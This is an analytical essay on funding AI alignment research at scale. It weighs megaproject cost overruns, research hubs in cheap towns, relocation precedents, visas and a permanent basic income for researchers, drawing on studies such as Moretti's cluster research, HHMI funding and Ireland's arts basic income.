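In Young's thread on megaprojects, one participant wrote that such projects seem to fail more often than others and to cost far more than predicted, so a funder should generally start one from scratch only when it has no other option. The participant preferred to start many small projects and quickly expand the ones that work, as Silicon Valley does.

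Others objected that this research mostly concerns dams and bridges that cost at least a billion dollars. The difference in size is smaller than it sounds, because a permanent commitment of $100 million a year is worth about $1.25 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. The critic worried less about size than about rigidity, such as when a funder gives a large sum for something untried, to be spent quickly on plans that cannot change.

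Nine in ten megaprojects go over budget, according to Flyvbjerg's *Introduction* (2017). On average, dams cost 96% more than planned, take 45% longer and meet 11% less demand than forecast, while rail projects cost 40% more and attract 34% less demand. Flyvbjerg also estimated that about one megaproject in a thousand meets its targets for cost, time and benefits. He multiplied three chances of one in ten, which is correct only if the three are independent, but projects that run late also tend to run over budget. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner gave a higher figure of 0.5% for projects in general. Just under half were on budget, and 8.5% were on budget and on time.

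Some kinds of project go over budget much more than others. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. Solar farms went 1% over budget on average, roads 15%, buildings 58%, IT projects 73% and stores for nuclear waste 233%. They argued that modular projects, which repeat one standard unit many times, are less risky because builders can learn from each unit. Their four modular types (solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines) went over budget by 12% on average, compared with 54% for everything else.

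This comparison makes the evidence for modular building look stronger than it is. The researchers had no independent measure of modularity, and the four project types they put in the modular group were the four with the lowest overruns in their data. They asked other researchers to repeat the test with new data. The Nepalese schools and the solar farms make the idea plausible, but the difference between 12% and 54% doesn't show how much a funder would save by dividing a project into units.

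The extreme cases matter more to a funder than the averages. Almost 19% of the non-modular projects went more than 50% over budget. The largest overruns were so extreme that the curve Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to them has no finite average, so a funder who set aside an extra 54% could still run out of money. Even an ordinary overrun can change a decision. The town in the earlier example was worth as much as $150 million of other grants, but would cost $158 million with the average overrun for buildings.

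*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) criticised the method of an influential 2002 paper by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, as well as its claim that planners underestimate costs through optimism or deliberate deception. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier, 2018) replied that a sound study must use the same starting point for every estimate and keep the outliers. National Highways, which builds England's main roads, kept its typical overrun to 2.4% across the 138 major schemes it completed between 2001 and 2016, and the later ones typically came in under budget. But it had far more experience than a charity planning its first town.

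### Does this record apply to research?

None of the 23 project types is research, although Flyvbjerg counts "big science" and the Manhattan Project as megaprojects. Running out of money also affects research differently. An unfinished bridge is useless, so its owner must find more money when the budget runs out. A research grant usually has a fixed budget, and researchers who run short produce less, which is harder to see than a cost overrun. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* reported that large IT projects deliver 56% less value than predicted, but nobody makes comparable predictions for alignment research.

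The cause of extreme overruns may be a better guide than their size. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found that a few of the 5,392 IT projects they studied had enormous overruns. They suggested that a fault in one component spreads to others that depend on it. Their computer simulation showed that such chain reactions could produce this pattern, though it doesn't prove that they did.

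Separate research projects have few links of this kind. If one of the 60 projects that AISI funded fails, the other 59 can continue. Planet Labs, a company that builds small satellites from standard parts, lost 26 of them when a rocket exploded in 2014 but quickly replaced them. A basic income or a set of fellowships would be similarly robust. A purpose-built town or a shared computing cluster would be more vulnerable, because one fault in the buildings or software could delay everyone.

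Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants also have no record of finished projects of their own. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they have begun to use reference class forecasting, which corrects an estimate using the overruns of similar projects that others have completed. The paper concedes that the risks of one field may not carry over to another, but calls the method the only practical way to correct early estimates for optimism. A funder could use it for the buildings and computers in an alignment megaproject, but would have to judge the research differently, because a programme in which most projects fail can still be worth its cost if one of them solves an important problem.

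### What to shrink

A useful trial keeps the feature that is supposed to make the project work and reduces something else. A trial of a hub could bring together just as many people for a shorter time. A trial of a permanent income could pay fewer people but still pay them for life, since people guaranteed money for only two years may choose safer work. Most of Kross's ideas could be tested this way, although several of the trials would leave an important question open.

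| Idea | What makes it hard to shrink | Smallest informative trial | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent basic income | Very little, except that the promise must last | Lifelong income for about 20 researchers, with the money set aside in advance | How many pretenders an open scheme would attract |
| Moving everyone to one place | Critical mass, plus fixed costs if the funder builds a town | Several hundred people in rented rooms for a month or more | Whether they would stay for years |
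| Worldwide halt to large training runs | Compulsion | A rehearsal of inspections at a few data centres that volunteer | Whether unwilling companies and states would obey |
| Schools and universities | The fixed costs of each school | One course at an existing university, then one school | Whether enough good teachers exist for a whole network |
| Extreme talent development | Fixed research costs and a wait of many years | Intensive tuition for a small group of children; genetic engineering has no quick trial | Whether the children would become good researchers |
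| Studies of "unteachable" skills | Almost nothing | One course for about 100 people, chosen by lot from 200 applicants | Whether the skill lasts and improves alignment research |
| A different balance between Goodharting and missed opportunities | Almost nothing | Grants, by lottery, to some applicants just below the usual standard | How applicants would behave once they knew the new rule |
| Everything at once | The obstacles of every part | A combination of two trials, such as a course followed by a month in a temporary hub | Effects that appear only at full size |

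## Would moving researchers to one cheap place help?

Kross imagined moving the whole field, "possibly by force", to one cheap place where people might live rent-free. People have tried small versions of this more often than anything else on his list. Moving would lower researchers' living costs, so the same money would support more of them. They would also see each other every day, and might pick up ideas and find collaborators they would otherwise miss.

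A researcher can already cut her rent by moving to a village away from her colleagues, or find colleagues by paying high rent in Berkeley. A new hub offers both low rent and colleagues only if it is cheap and many people come. If it stays half empty, everyone in it can end up worse off.

### A hotel in Blackpool

The longest trial began in 2018, when Greg Colbourn opened the EA Hotel in Blackpool, an English seaside town with very cheap property. A charity now runs it as the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR). It gives about 20 people at a time free or subsidised rooms, meals and a moderate stipend while they study, do research or start charitable projects. AI safety is one of several subjects they work on.

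CEEALAR has put its running costs at £12,500 a month, or £625 (about $800) per resident. At that rate, a thousand people would cost £7.5 million a year. The charity profile *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* lists total spending of between £133,000 and £212,000 a year from 2021 to 2024. These costs are low partly because residents live simply in an old building. In November 2025 its original roof was in danger of collapse, and the charity needed £30,000 to repair it.

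Low costs have not kept CEEALAR's hotel full. Its *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) gives average occupancy as 56%, against a target of 80%, and attributes the shortfall partly to a shortage of money during the year. Many of a hotel's costs are the same however many rooms are occupied, so by reaching its target CEEALAR could have spread those costs over 43% more people.

The evidence on what residents achieve is weaker. CEEALAR (2025) reported 66 grantees that year, 36% more than the year before, and a 106% increase in productivity compared with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. Residents may also judge free housing generously because they benefit from it. The charity could run a fairly simple randomised test by drawing lots among suitable applicants whenever it had too few rooms, then comparing the two groups' work a year later.

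CEEALAR's best example is ML4Good, which runs short training courses in AI safety. The organisers of ML4Good's British project met at the hotel. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, and by late 2025 it had an 18-month grant to run 18 courses. A few successes like this could justify CEEALAR's budget of under £200,000 a year. The trustees aim for half of residents to go on to further study, internships or work that benefits the public, and do not expect most to produce a success on that scale.

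Free rent also attracts people who care more about living for free than about doing research. CEEALAR offers short stays at first and asks for evidence of progress before extending them, and its staff see residents work every day. *What are some low-cost outside-the-box ways to do/fund alignment research?* proposed a stricter filter for another cheap hub. An organisation such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would certify researchers based on their past work. That would keep out most pretenders, but also the beginners and people with unusual ideas whom CEEALAR was set up to help.

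After seven years, the hotel still had no secure income. In November 2025 it had enough money for about four months. It reported a 2026 budget of £270,000 and a funding gap of £330,000, which are consistent only if the gap includes something outside the budget, such as reserves. A hub that can promise residents only a few months will struggle to attract anyone who has to give up a lease or a job to come.

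### Vermont and the Bahamas

Cavendish Labs chose the village of Cavendish, Vermont, for a new institute working on AI safety and pandemic prevention. Its founders liked the countryside and the low cost of living. They found a place for their first summer at less than a dollar per square foot per month, and planned to live and work on different floors of the same building. Some supporters hoped researchers could eventually live there for years on their savings.

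The founders knew that isolation would be a problem. They promised to visit Boston, just under three hours away, at least once a month, and to invite a changing group of visitors. A small team can afford such trips, but they help less if a researcher needs to talk to someone at an AI company several times a week. Most of those companies are on the other side of the country.

In late 2021, FTX's charitable foundation invited people from the effective altruism movement to spend up to six months in the Bahamas, where the exchange had its headquarters. It offered them travel, housing, a shared office and a $10,000 stipend. Nassau is expensive, so the visits brought people together but saved nothing on rent. They depended on one company and ended when it collapsed in November 2022.

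### Shared offices in Berkeley and London

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran a shared office in Berkeley, the field's most expensive location, from August 2021 to March 2023. It was for people working on AI risk and related causes. Lightcone's staff explained the closure in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* and reported monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors, plus perhaps $75,000 a year in staff time. The total was about $1.4 million a year. The staff estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office in all, including guests and people who came only for parties.

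Ben Pace, who helped run it, thought few new projects had come out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. He had hoped that members would help each other grow, but most did not. The exceptions included a series of mathematics talks and some teams working on how training shapes a model's values. His account is evidence against the idea that people will start working together once they share a space.

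But the benefits of an office are hard to detect in Berkeley, because many of the office's users already lived nearby and could meet without it. A hub that brought together researchers from twenty countries would create more new contacts. Before the office closed, Pace also interviewed the leaders of three organisations based there and 13 other members, and learned of good effects he had not known about.

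Lightcone closed the office mainly because its leader, Oliver Habryka, had come to doubt whether the movement around it was doing more good than harm, not because it had failed as a workplace. FTX's collapse strengthened those doubts, and he no longer wanted to help everyone in the movement indiscriminately. He also worried that the office had created a social hierarchy, and regretted giving in to pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people. A funder who controls the only hub in a field would face that pressure on a larger scale, because refusing someone a desk there could end their career.

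Many people had come for two and a half months through a training programme. Pace would have preferred to start by meeting them at a workshop of about four days and then invest in the best of them. He imagined something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, with a small office for independent researchers. He wrote that an office is hard to experiment with because its managers have promised members a basic service and must then mostly leave them alone.

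The London Initiative for Safe AI opened a shared office in 2023. Its users have included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and several training programmes. London is no cheaper than most of the places they could have chosen, but Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute are both there. Organisations that could work anywhere keep paying to be near such institutions, which suggests they value that access more than the rent they could save elsewhere.

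### MIRI thinks about leaving

MIRI, one of the oldest alignment organisations, openly considered leaving the Bay Area in 2021. It looked at places north of New York City and in Washington State, and asked LessWrong readers for advice. One reader pointed out that housing in Phoenix, Salt Lake City, Colorado Springs and Austin cost less than half as much as in the Bay Area, and that a housing cost index put Phoenix at a fifth of Berkeley's level.

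Another participant in *MIRI location optimization and related topics discussion* worried that a "research institute in the woods" would suit only one version of the future and leave MIRI less able to adapt. Someone replied that if MIRI hoped to grow a hundredfold, it should pick a city where top researchers already want to live, though they granted that the people MIRI needed might not like technology hubs. A reader who had lived an hour or more outside New York said the trip into the city was a big hassle and that they rarely made it, and advised MIRI to try the exact commute first.

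MIRI discussed leaving Berkeley for a long time but stayed, even though its staff was small and already worked together. A funder trying to move a thousand people from dozens of competing organisations should expect much harder negotiations.

### How much does being near colleagues help?

The best evidence on the second promised gain comes from a study of inventors. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, used American patents from 1971 to 2007 to test whether people invent more when others in their field live nearby. He defined a cluster as everyone who patents in the same field and city in a given year. Talented people tend to move to big clusters, so simply comparing Silicon Valley with Ohio would mix up the effect of the place with the effect of their talent. Moretti therefore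 followed the same inventors as the clusters around them grew or shrank.

Moretti found an elasticity of about 0.07, meaning that a 1% larger cluster raises each inventor's patent output by about 0.07%. An inventor produces about 5% more if their cluster doubles in size, and about 17% more if they move to one ten times as large. The increase came after the move, which makes it less likely that inventors moved because their careers were already improving.

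He also studied Rochester, New York, where digital photography ruined Kodak, the city's largest high-tech employer. Between 1996 and 2007, Rochester's cluster shrank by about half. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or in photography became about a fifth less productive than similar inventors elsewhere. The general estimate implies a loss of only about 5%. Perhaps these inventors lost investors and suppliers as well as colleagues, or perhaps a city's decline harms research in ways that cluster size does not measure.

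Patents are a poor measure of alignment research, which often leads to no product. Alignment researchers may also gain more from conversation than engineers do, because they disagree about what the problem is. Still, Moretti's figures are a sensible starting point. Nearby colleagues make researchers somewhat more productive, but a funder should want strong evidence before assuming a hub would double anyone's output.

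Moretti counted everyone in a field as part of a cluster, including competitors, and the Bay Area has far more people who work on AI in general than on alignment. If alignment researchers learn a lot from these other AI workers, Kross's plan for a separate alignment town would move them away from most of the people they learn from.

### When a government moves its researchers

In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved most positions at two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. The Economic Research Service studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture funds university research. The department said the move would save about $300 million over 15 years and bring staff closer to farmers. About 550 positions were due to move, but roughly three-quarters of the affected employees left the agencies instead.

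The Agricultural and Applied Economics Association, a professional body, calculated that the move would cost taxpayers between $83 million and $182 million once it counted the value of research lost to resignations, which the department had left out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Economic Research Service had published fewer reports after the move and that the other agency had taken longer to process grants. Within about two years both had largely recovered their size and output, but most of their staff were new.

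Britain's Office for National Statistics had a similar experience when it moved its headquarters from London to Newport in South Wales in the 2000s. About 90% of its London staff chose not to go. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, concluded in his 2016 review of British economic statistics that the loss of expertise had seriously harmed the office's work, though the harm was not necessarily permanent.

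Neither move closely resembles a research hub. The agencies moved staff out of capital cities to save money or spread jobs around the country, without promising better colleagues or free housing. A hub that researchers had asked for would keep more of them. But these moves were within one country, and most people still refused. If three-quarters of the roughly 1,100 people in AI safety also refused, about 275 would move.

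Recovery would also be harder in alignment, because only a few people can lead an alignment research programme, whereas a statistics office can hire trained economists from many universities. Two years of weaker work would be a serious loss if very capable AI systems arrive soon.

### Towns built for science

The Soviet Union and Japan went further and built whole towns for researchers. In 1957 the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev persuaded the Soviet leadership to found Akademgorodok in the forest outside Novosibirsk, about 2,800 kilometres east of Moscow. Scientists who moved there got better housing than most Soviet citizens, and young ones could run a laboratory years earlier than they could in Moscow. The town soon had strong institutes in mathematics, nuclear physics and genetics.

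The town's distance from Moscow helped at first. Geneticists could work there while Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics and had the Soviet leadership's support, still dominated biology elsewhere in the country. Dmitri Belyaev's long experiment on breeding tame foxes began in Novosibirsk in this period. But the town depended on the state for everything. After some residents signed a letter in 1968 protesting political trials, the authorities punished signatories and closed the town's best-known social club. When state funding collapsed in the 1990s, many scientists left.

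Japan decided in 1963 to build Tsukuba about 60 kilometres from Tokyo, partly to relieve crowding in the capital. By 1980 it had moved more than 40 national research and educational institutions there, at a cost of over a trillion yen. Early residents found the town dull and isolated, and some researchers left their families in Tokyo. A fast railway to the capital did not open until 2005. The government did succeed in gathering researchers, and Tsukuba now has around 20,000.

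It was less successful at making them work together. In *Technopoles of the World* (1994), Manuel Castells and Peter Hall found that Tsukuba's institutes had strong ties to the ministries that ran them but weak ties to one another. They described a similar lack of links between institutes in Akademgorodok. These findings, along with Pace's account of the Berkeley office, give reason to doubt that putting researchers near each other is enough to make them collaborate. A funder could pay for joint projects and let people change teams easily, which a ministry with its own institute has little reason to do.

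Both towns also took a long time to develop. In Tsukuba, 17 years passed between the decision to build the town and the arrival of most institutes. Anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years would have to rent existing buildings rather than build a new town.

### What a hub for 1,000 people would cost

The table compares the cost of a year in the Bay Area with that of a year in a cheap town that already has enough homes and offices. All the prices are assumed round numbers. The comparison assumes that all 1,000 people would otherwise live in the Bay Area, which is the case where moving saves the most, and it ignores differences in the cost of food and other goods.

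| Item | Bay Area | Cheap hub |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | $36 million ($3,000 a month each) | $12 million ($1,000 a month each) |
| Desks | $12 million ($1,000 a month each) | $6 million ($500 a month each) |
| Travel, at $1,500 a trip | $3 million (two trips each) | $9 million (six trips each) |
| Staff to run the hub | None | $4 million (40 people at $100,000) |
| Moving | None | $4 million ($20,000 each, spread over five years) |
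| **Total per year** | **$51 million** | **$35 million** |

The hub saves $16 million a year, enough to pay for another 80 researchers at the $200,000 a year per person assumed earlier. The whole group costs $200 million a year, so the saving is 8%. The move is therefore a mistake if it makes the group more than 8% less productive.

A loss of that size is plausible. If the researchers currently learn from a network of 10,000 AI specialists in the Bay Area and would have only each other in the hub, Moretti's elasticity implies that their output would fall by about 14%. That loss would be worth $28 million a year, much more than the saving. Regular trips back would recover some of the lost output.

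Now suppose that alignment researchers learn only from each other, and that they start out scattered, with 300 in the largest group. Bringing 1,000 together would make even that group about 8% more productive, and people who had worked alone would gain more. But researchers who live in cheaper cities than San Francisco would save less rent, so the productivity gains and the savings would go largely to different people. Those already in the Bay Area would save the most money and gain the fewest colleagues.

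Staff at AI companies would lose far more than they saved. If 200 of the 1,000 researchers earn $600,000 a year, including shares, at companies that require them to come to the office, and the hub would pay them $150,000, each would give up $450,000 a year to save $24,000 in rent. A funder who made up the difference would spend another $90 million a year, more than five times what the hub saves. These researchers would also lose access to unreleased models and to the colleagues who build them, which the funder could not replace with money alone unless the companies agreed.

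Companies might open offices in a hub if it were large enough. But they would have little reason to do so before it was full, and their own researchers would have little reason to move there until the offices existed.

Building a town would probably cost more than renting. A thousand homes at $200,000 each and $60 million of offices would cost $260 million, not counting roads, schools or clinics. At the 8% discount rate used earlier for permanent commitments, that is about $21 million a year, compared with $18 million for the rented homes and desks in the table. With the average 58% overrun for buildings, the cost would rise to $411 million, or $33 million a year. Construction makes sense only if no town with spare housing is suitable, and the example of Blackpool suggests that some are.

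The hub could probably match CEEALAR's £625 a month, and save much more, only for people willing to live as CEEALAR's residents do. CEEALAR wants to raise its standards to attract people used to more comfort. An experienced researcher with a partner and two children needs a house, a school and work for the partner, and small cheap towns are often short of jobs.

A hub for 1,000 people is also ambitious. AI safety had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, many of them at AI companies, so the hub would need nearly everyone in the field, including policy staff, or many newcomers. A hub for 100 independent researchers and beginners seems more realistic. They have the least contact with AI companies to lose, and saving $24,000 a year matters most to people with small grants or none.

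### Visas

Kross wanted every alignment researcher in one place, but no country lets everyone in. A hub in the United States would exclude people who could not get visas. Others would depend on an employer for permission to stay, so they might be afraid to leave a weak project or start their own.

GradientDissenter, who wrote the list of ways to spend very large sums, suggested buying "gold cards", which give permanent US residence in return for a payment to the government. At $1 million each, cards for about 100 foreign researchers would cost $100 million. That estimate may be too low for a charity, because when the scheme began in 2025 the price was $1 million for individuals paying for themselves but $2 million for employers paying for someone else.

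The suggestion was for researchers already in the country on visas, so the money would mostly buy security for people who are working anyway. At CEEALAR's rates, a million dollars could instead support one person in Blackpool for about a century. The card is worth buying only for a researcher who would otherwise have to leave and who could do far less good work abroad.

Cheaper kinds of help may achieve more. In *Sixteen schemes for AI safety*, Chen (2026) pointed to a fellowship that uses the J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors, to bring in researchers and founders. A funder could also put the hub in a country that is easier to enter. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page lists an office in Serbia for "frugal" AI safety researchers. Its organiser, Dušan Nešić, also a trustee of CEEALAR, chose a place outside the European Union with a convenient time zone and favourable visa rules,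 especially for Chinese and Russian citizens. The project had raised about $10,500, or about a hundredth of the price of one gold card.

### Too many eggs in one basket

When Kross posted his list, one LessWrong reader objected that a single nuclear missile could destroy everything at a single site. A reader of the Vermont plan had made the opposite point about Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory whose site the American government chose partly because it was remote and hard to bomb. A lost lease, a change in visa law or a bankrupt donor is more likely than a missile to shut down an alignment hub. Donors can go bankrupt quickly, as FTX did.

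Two hubs would remove most of this danger. By Moretti's estimate, splitting 1,000 researchers into two groups of 500 would make each researcher only about 5% less productive. People who fell out with colleagues in one hub could also move to the other without leaving the field. The field already has some of this protection, with large groups in the Bay Area and London and smaller ones elsewhere.

The same reader's second objection is harder to answer. Alignment has no agreed method, so it needs people to explore many unusual ideas, and researchers who spend every day together may come to share the same mistakes. Habryka reported that many people he talked to thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley or getting some distance from its social scene, though he did not know whether their work had improved. This is a reason to move researchers to cheap places outside Berkeley, but not all to the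 same one, because the social scene would move with them.

Akademgorodok's geneticists are a partial answer to this objection. They kept an unpopular line of work alive because they had moved away from the centre of power. But they disagreed with most Soviet biologists, and if the government had sent every biologist to Siberia, Lysenko's followers would have gone too. The reader preferred many short collaborations between a few people, which would spread ideas without making everyone live in one culture. These would cost much less than a town and fit Pace's wish for a continuous festival.

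Stephen McAleese doubted that anyone could recreate the Bay Area's culture from above, and thought that China had tried and failed. Tsukuba's experience partly supports him. But an alignment hub does not need investors or thousands of start-ups, and a few dozen people who want to read each other's drafts may be enough. A funder cannot order people to want this, so it would do better to start with teams that already get on well and let them choose whom to invite.

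When researchers live together, people who quarrel at work also have to see each other at home, and a scandal in one house can damage everyone's reputation. These problems are greatest in a single building like the EA Hotel (now CEEALAR), though it has kept its bedrooms well apart from its workspace. They are much smaller in a town where people rent their own flats and work for separate organisations.

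Forcing researchers to move would make nearly everything worse. A democratic government has no ordinary legal power to move citizens because of their research interests, and none over people who live abroad. Even with that power, it could not make them think hard about alignment once they arrived, and researchers could avoid the move by claiming to work on something else. Aspiring researchers would have the most reason to do this, since they have invested the least in the field. The Agriculture Department used a milder threat, telling staff to move or lose their jobs, and most of them left.

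## Would a guaranteed income for alignment researchers work?

Of all Kross's ideas, a basic income with no end date would disrupt researchers' lives the least, because they could accept it and stay where they are. It would cost more per person than free housing in a cheap town, but it would also help people who cannot leave their families or their countries.

### Living from grant to grant

In 2026, independent researchers still depend mainly on fixed-term grants. They send a plan and a budget to a fund such as the Long-Term Future Fund, or post them on Manifund, where individual donors choose what to support. The grants commonly last a year or less, so successful applicants soon have to apply again. Even large organisations get only a little longer. For example, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos, which helps people start careers in AI safety, $50 million for two years.

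One researcher who replied to Kross's list wrote that no adult with responsibilities feels secure working "contract to contract". The stories of late grants and cash loans between colleagues came from the same reply, so they can't show how common the delays were. But the researcher admitted to softening the comment because of pending grant applications, and others in that position may not complain at all.

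Short grants also affect what people study, because someone who must show results in six months will choose a project that can produce them by then. One LessWrong reader described being torn between learning what gets people jobs and learning the background needed for alignment research. The same reader feared that the field was losing sheltered, absent-minded people who might have very good ideas but could not live with so much risk.

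### What the promise would cost

Paying 1,000 people $60,000 a year before tax would cost $60 million a year, which is below Todd's threshold for a megaproject. To promise the money permanently, a funder would need an endowment of $1.5 billion, or $1.5 million per person. This assumes the fund pays out 4% of its value each year, a common rule for making money last. At the 8% rate used earlier for permanent commitments, half as much would be enough, but a fund that must pay in bad years as well as good ones cannot count on earning 8%.

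The donor would also have to sell any AI shares first, because if their price halved, the same $60 million would be 8% of what was left.

The table shows what happens if more people claim the income but only 1,000 of them do real alignment research.

| Claimants | Cost per year | Endowment at 4% | Yearly cost per real researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60 million | $1.5 billion | $60,000 |
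| 3,000 | $180 million | $4.5 billion | $180,000 |
| 10,000 | $600 million | $15 billion | $600,000 |

If a conventional position costs about $200,000 a year, as assumed earlier, the guaranteed income is a cheaper way to support a researcher as long as at least 30% of claimants are genuine. This comparison somewhat favors the income, because the $200,000 also covers computing and overheads.

The number of claimants depends on the offer. Ireland pays some artists a basic income of €325 ($386) a week (Ronald, 2026, *Ireland is paying artists a basic income in a pioneering scheme*). That is a third of $60,000 a year, yet more than 10,000 people in a country of about five million applied in 2026. There are far more artists than alignment researchers, but a worldwide offer three times as large could easily attract 10,000 people willing to read some papers and call themselves researchers.

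The funder must also decide whether people with a salary receive the income too. If they do, much of the money goes to people who were already secure, and their employers may offer smaller raises. If people lose the income when they take a job, nonprofits will find it harder to hire, because a $90,000 salary would pay only $30,000 more than the guaranteed income.

### Who counts as a researcher?

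A LessWrong reader asked Kross how he would distinguish people working on alignment from scammers. Much of the work is reading and thinking, and an honest researcher can go a year without a result. A funder could ask for past papers, but this would exclude beginners. It could ask for a research plan, but that would amount to a grant application. Or it could ask for a yearly account of the work, but someone would have to read it and decide whether to continue the payments.

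The word "solely" in Kross's proposal is also a problem. A lecturer who spends half the week teaching would not qualify. A researcher who came to believe that regulation mattered more than alignment research would lose $60,000 a year by acting on that belief.

A single test at the start would take less time than a new application every year, but mistakes would be more expensive. Giving the wrong person a lifelong income would tie up $1.5 million, whereas a mistaken one-year grant wastes $60,000. A careful funder would therefore examine each applicant more closely than grantmakers do now, and applicants would work harder to impress the funder.

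Ireland faced this problem when it piloted a basic income for artists. From August 2022 to February 2026, the pilot paid 2,000 arts workers chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*). Because of the lottery, officials didn't have to judge whose art was better, but they still had to decide who was an artist.

That became harder when the government made the scheme permanent. Officials now draw names first and check eligibility afterwards, according to The Journal's *Four of five applicants for Basic Income for the Arts scheme*. By early December 2026 they had confirmed only 1,247 of the 2,000 recipients. Of the people ruled ineligible, 166 had appealed, and officials had refused 150 of those appeals and not yet decided the other 16. Rejected applicants called the process "prejudicial" and "maddening" in The Irish Times'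 *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026).

Baker considers the new scheme more restrictive and bureaucratic than the pilot. He writes for a network that promotes unconditional basic income, so he has little sympathy for any eligibility rules, but the delays are real. Eligibility would probably be harder to check for alignment researchers than for artists, because a painter can show an official an exhibition or a sale, while alignment researchers disagree about which work counts.

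Still, the Irish lottery suggests a compromise. A funder could set a low standard, such as one piece of public work that two researchers consider a serious attempt, and draw lots among everyone who meets it. This would admit some pretenders, but the scheme can work with quite a few of them if 30% of claimants are genuine.

### Would people still do good work?

The same reader asked what would motivate people who are paid the same whatever they produce. The best evidence that security improves research comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appoints biologists for five years at a time and lets them change direction whenever they like. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, pays for a specified project, typically for three to five years, and is less forgiving of failure.

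*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 69 HHMI investigators with 348 NIH-funded biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of its funding with their talent. The economists therefore measured how each scientist's output changed after the appointment, and gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI group.

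HHMI appointment raised the number of papers investigators published by 39% and the number among the 1% most cited by 97%. The investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect from people who take bigger risks. Their output exceeded the other group's only after four or five years, so a two-year trial of a basic income could miss the benefit completely.

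The 97% estimate is uncertain. Its standard error implies a range from roughly 23% to 215%, and a simpler version of the same comparison gave 44%. The research blog Nintil called the effect "perhaps too good to be true". Azoulay and his co-authors could not rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. HHMI investigators also published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH money, so some of the gain may come from larger budgets.

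HHMI also does not offer anything like an unconditional income. It ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second. The first review was lenient, while the second depended heavily on what the scientist had published. This matches a theory by Manso, one of the three economists, that funders who want people to explore should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give prompt feedback. Researchers with a permanent income could fail without losing it, but they would get no reward for success and no feedback. The study is therefore better evidence for long grants with a lenient first review than for abolishing review.

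The Irish pilot comes closer to Kross's idea, because the payments did not depend on what artists produced. The department that ran it tracked a control group of about 1,000 applicants, chosen at random, who received only a small fee for taking part. After two years, recipients spent 11 hours a week more on their art than the control group and produced more works, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. They were also less anxious and depressed. Random selection makes it unlikely that recipients were more dedicated to begin with, but the figures come from surveys, and recipients had a reason to speak well of the scheme.

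The state paid €325 a week, or about €30 before tax for each extra hour of art. Recipients made some of that time by working less in other jobs. An alignment researcher on a full-time grant has no other job to cut back, so the result applies best to people who do alignment research in the evenings after unrelated work. The payment did not change how likely artists were to apply for arts funding, which suggests that an income might not save researchers much time on grant applications.

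The pilot's value also depends on which benefits one counts. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over 100 million* reported that consultants put the net cost at just under €72 million and the benefits at more than €100 million. Almost €80 million of the benefits came from the artists' own wellbeing. The public's enjoyment of the art was worth an estimated €16.9 million, less than a quarter of the cost. An alignment funder wants safer AI rather than happier researchers, so the €16.9 million is the more relevant figure. However, it measures what audiences would pay, so it would miss the value of a work whose importance nobody recognised for years.

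Neither study tests a lifelong promise. Irish artists can receive the money for only three years in any six, even under the "permanent" scheme.

### Equipment and staff

Kross's critic also doubted that a minimum income would pay for equipment and assistants. The critic thought the proposal treated alignment as "some unqualified person sitting in a chair thinking", whereas real progress needs qualified people doing practical work. Ordinary research grants already cover both the person and the tools.

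In their first year on a guaranteed income, Irish artists spent €550 a month more than the control group on equipment, materials, advertising and workspace, almost 40% of the payment, according to The Irish Times (2024). An alignment researcher who spent the same share of a $60,000 income on computing would have about $24,000 a year for it. Assuming a powerful AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, this would keep one running all year. That is enough for many experiments on small models, but not to pay an assistant or train a large model. HHMI's investigators typically lead groups of 10 to 25 people, which no personal income could support.

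One way to cover these costs would be to share out research budgets as well as incomes. In *How much would each researcher receive*, Vaesen and Katzav (2017) calculated each researcher's share if governments divided research money equally instead of awarding it by competition. They divided each country's annual competitive funding by its number of university faculty and multiplied the result by five. Over five years, each researcher would get about $507,000 in the Netherlands, $599,000 in the United States and $364,000 in Britain. In the first two countries, this would pay for as many doctoral students and postdocs as faculty now employ, with $160,000 and $418,000 left over for travel and equipment. The British figures are less certain because universities may spend part of the money on faculty salaries.

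This is an estimate, not a trial, so it doesn't show whether the research would improve. It does show that equal shares could be large enough to be useful. Competing for grants also takes time away from research. Vaesen and Katzav cite an estimate that applicants to a single Australian medical funder lost about 400 years of research time in 2012 to writing proposals that failed.

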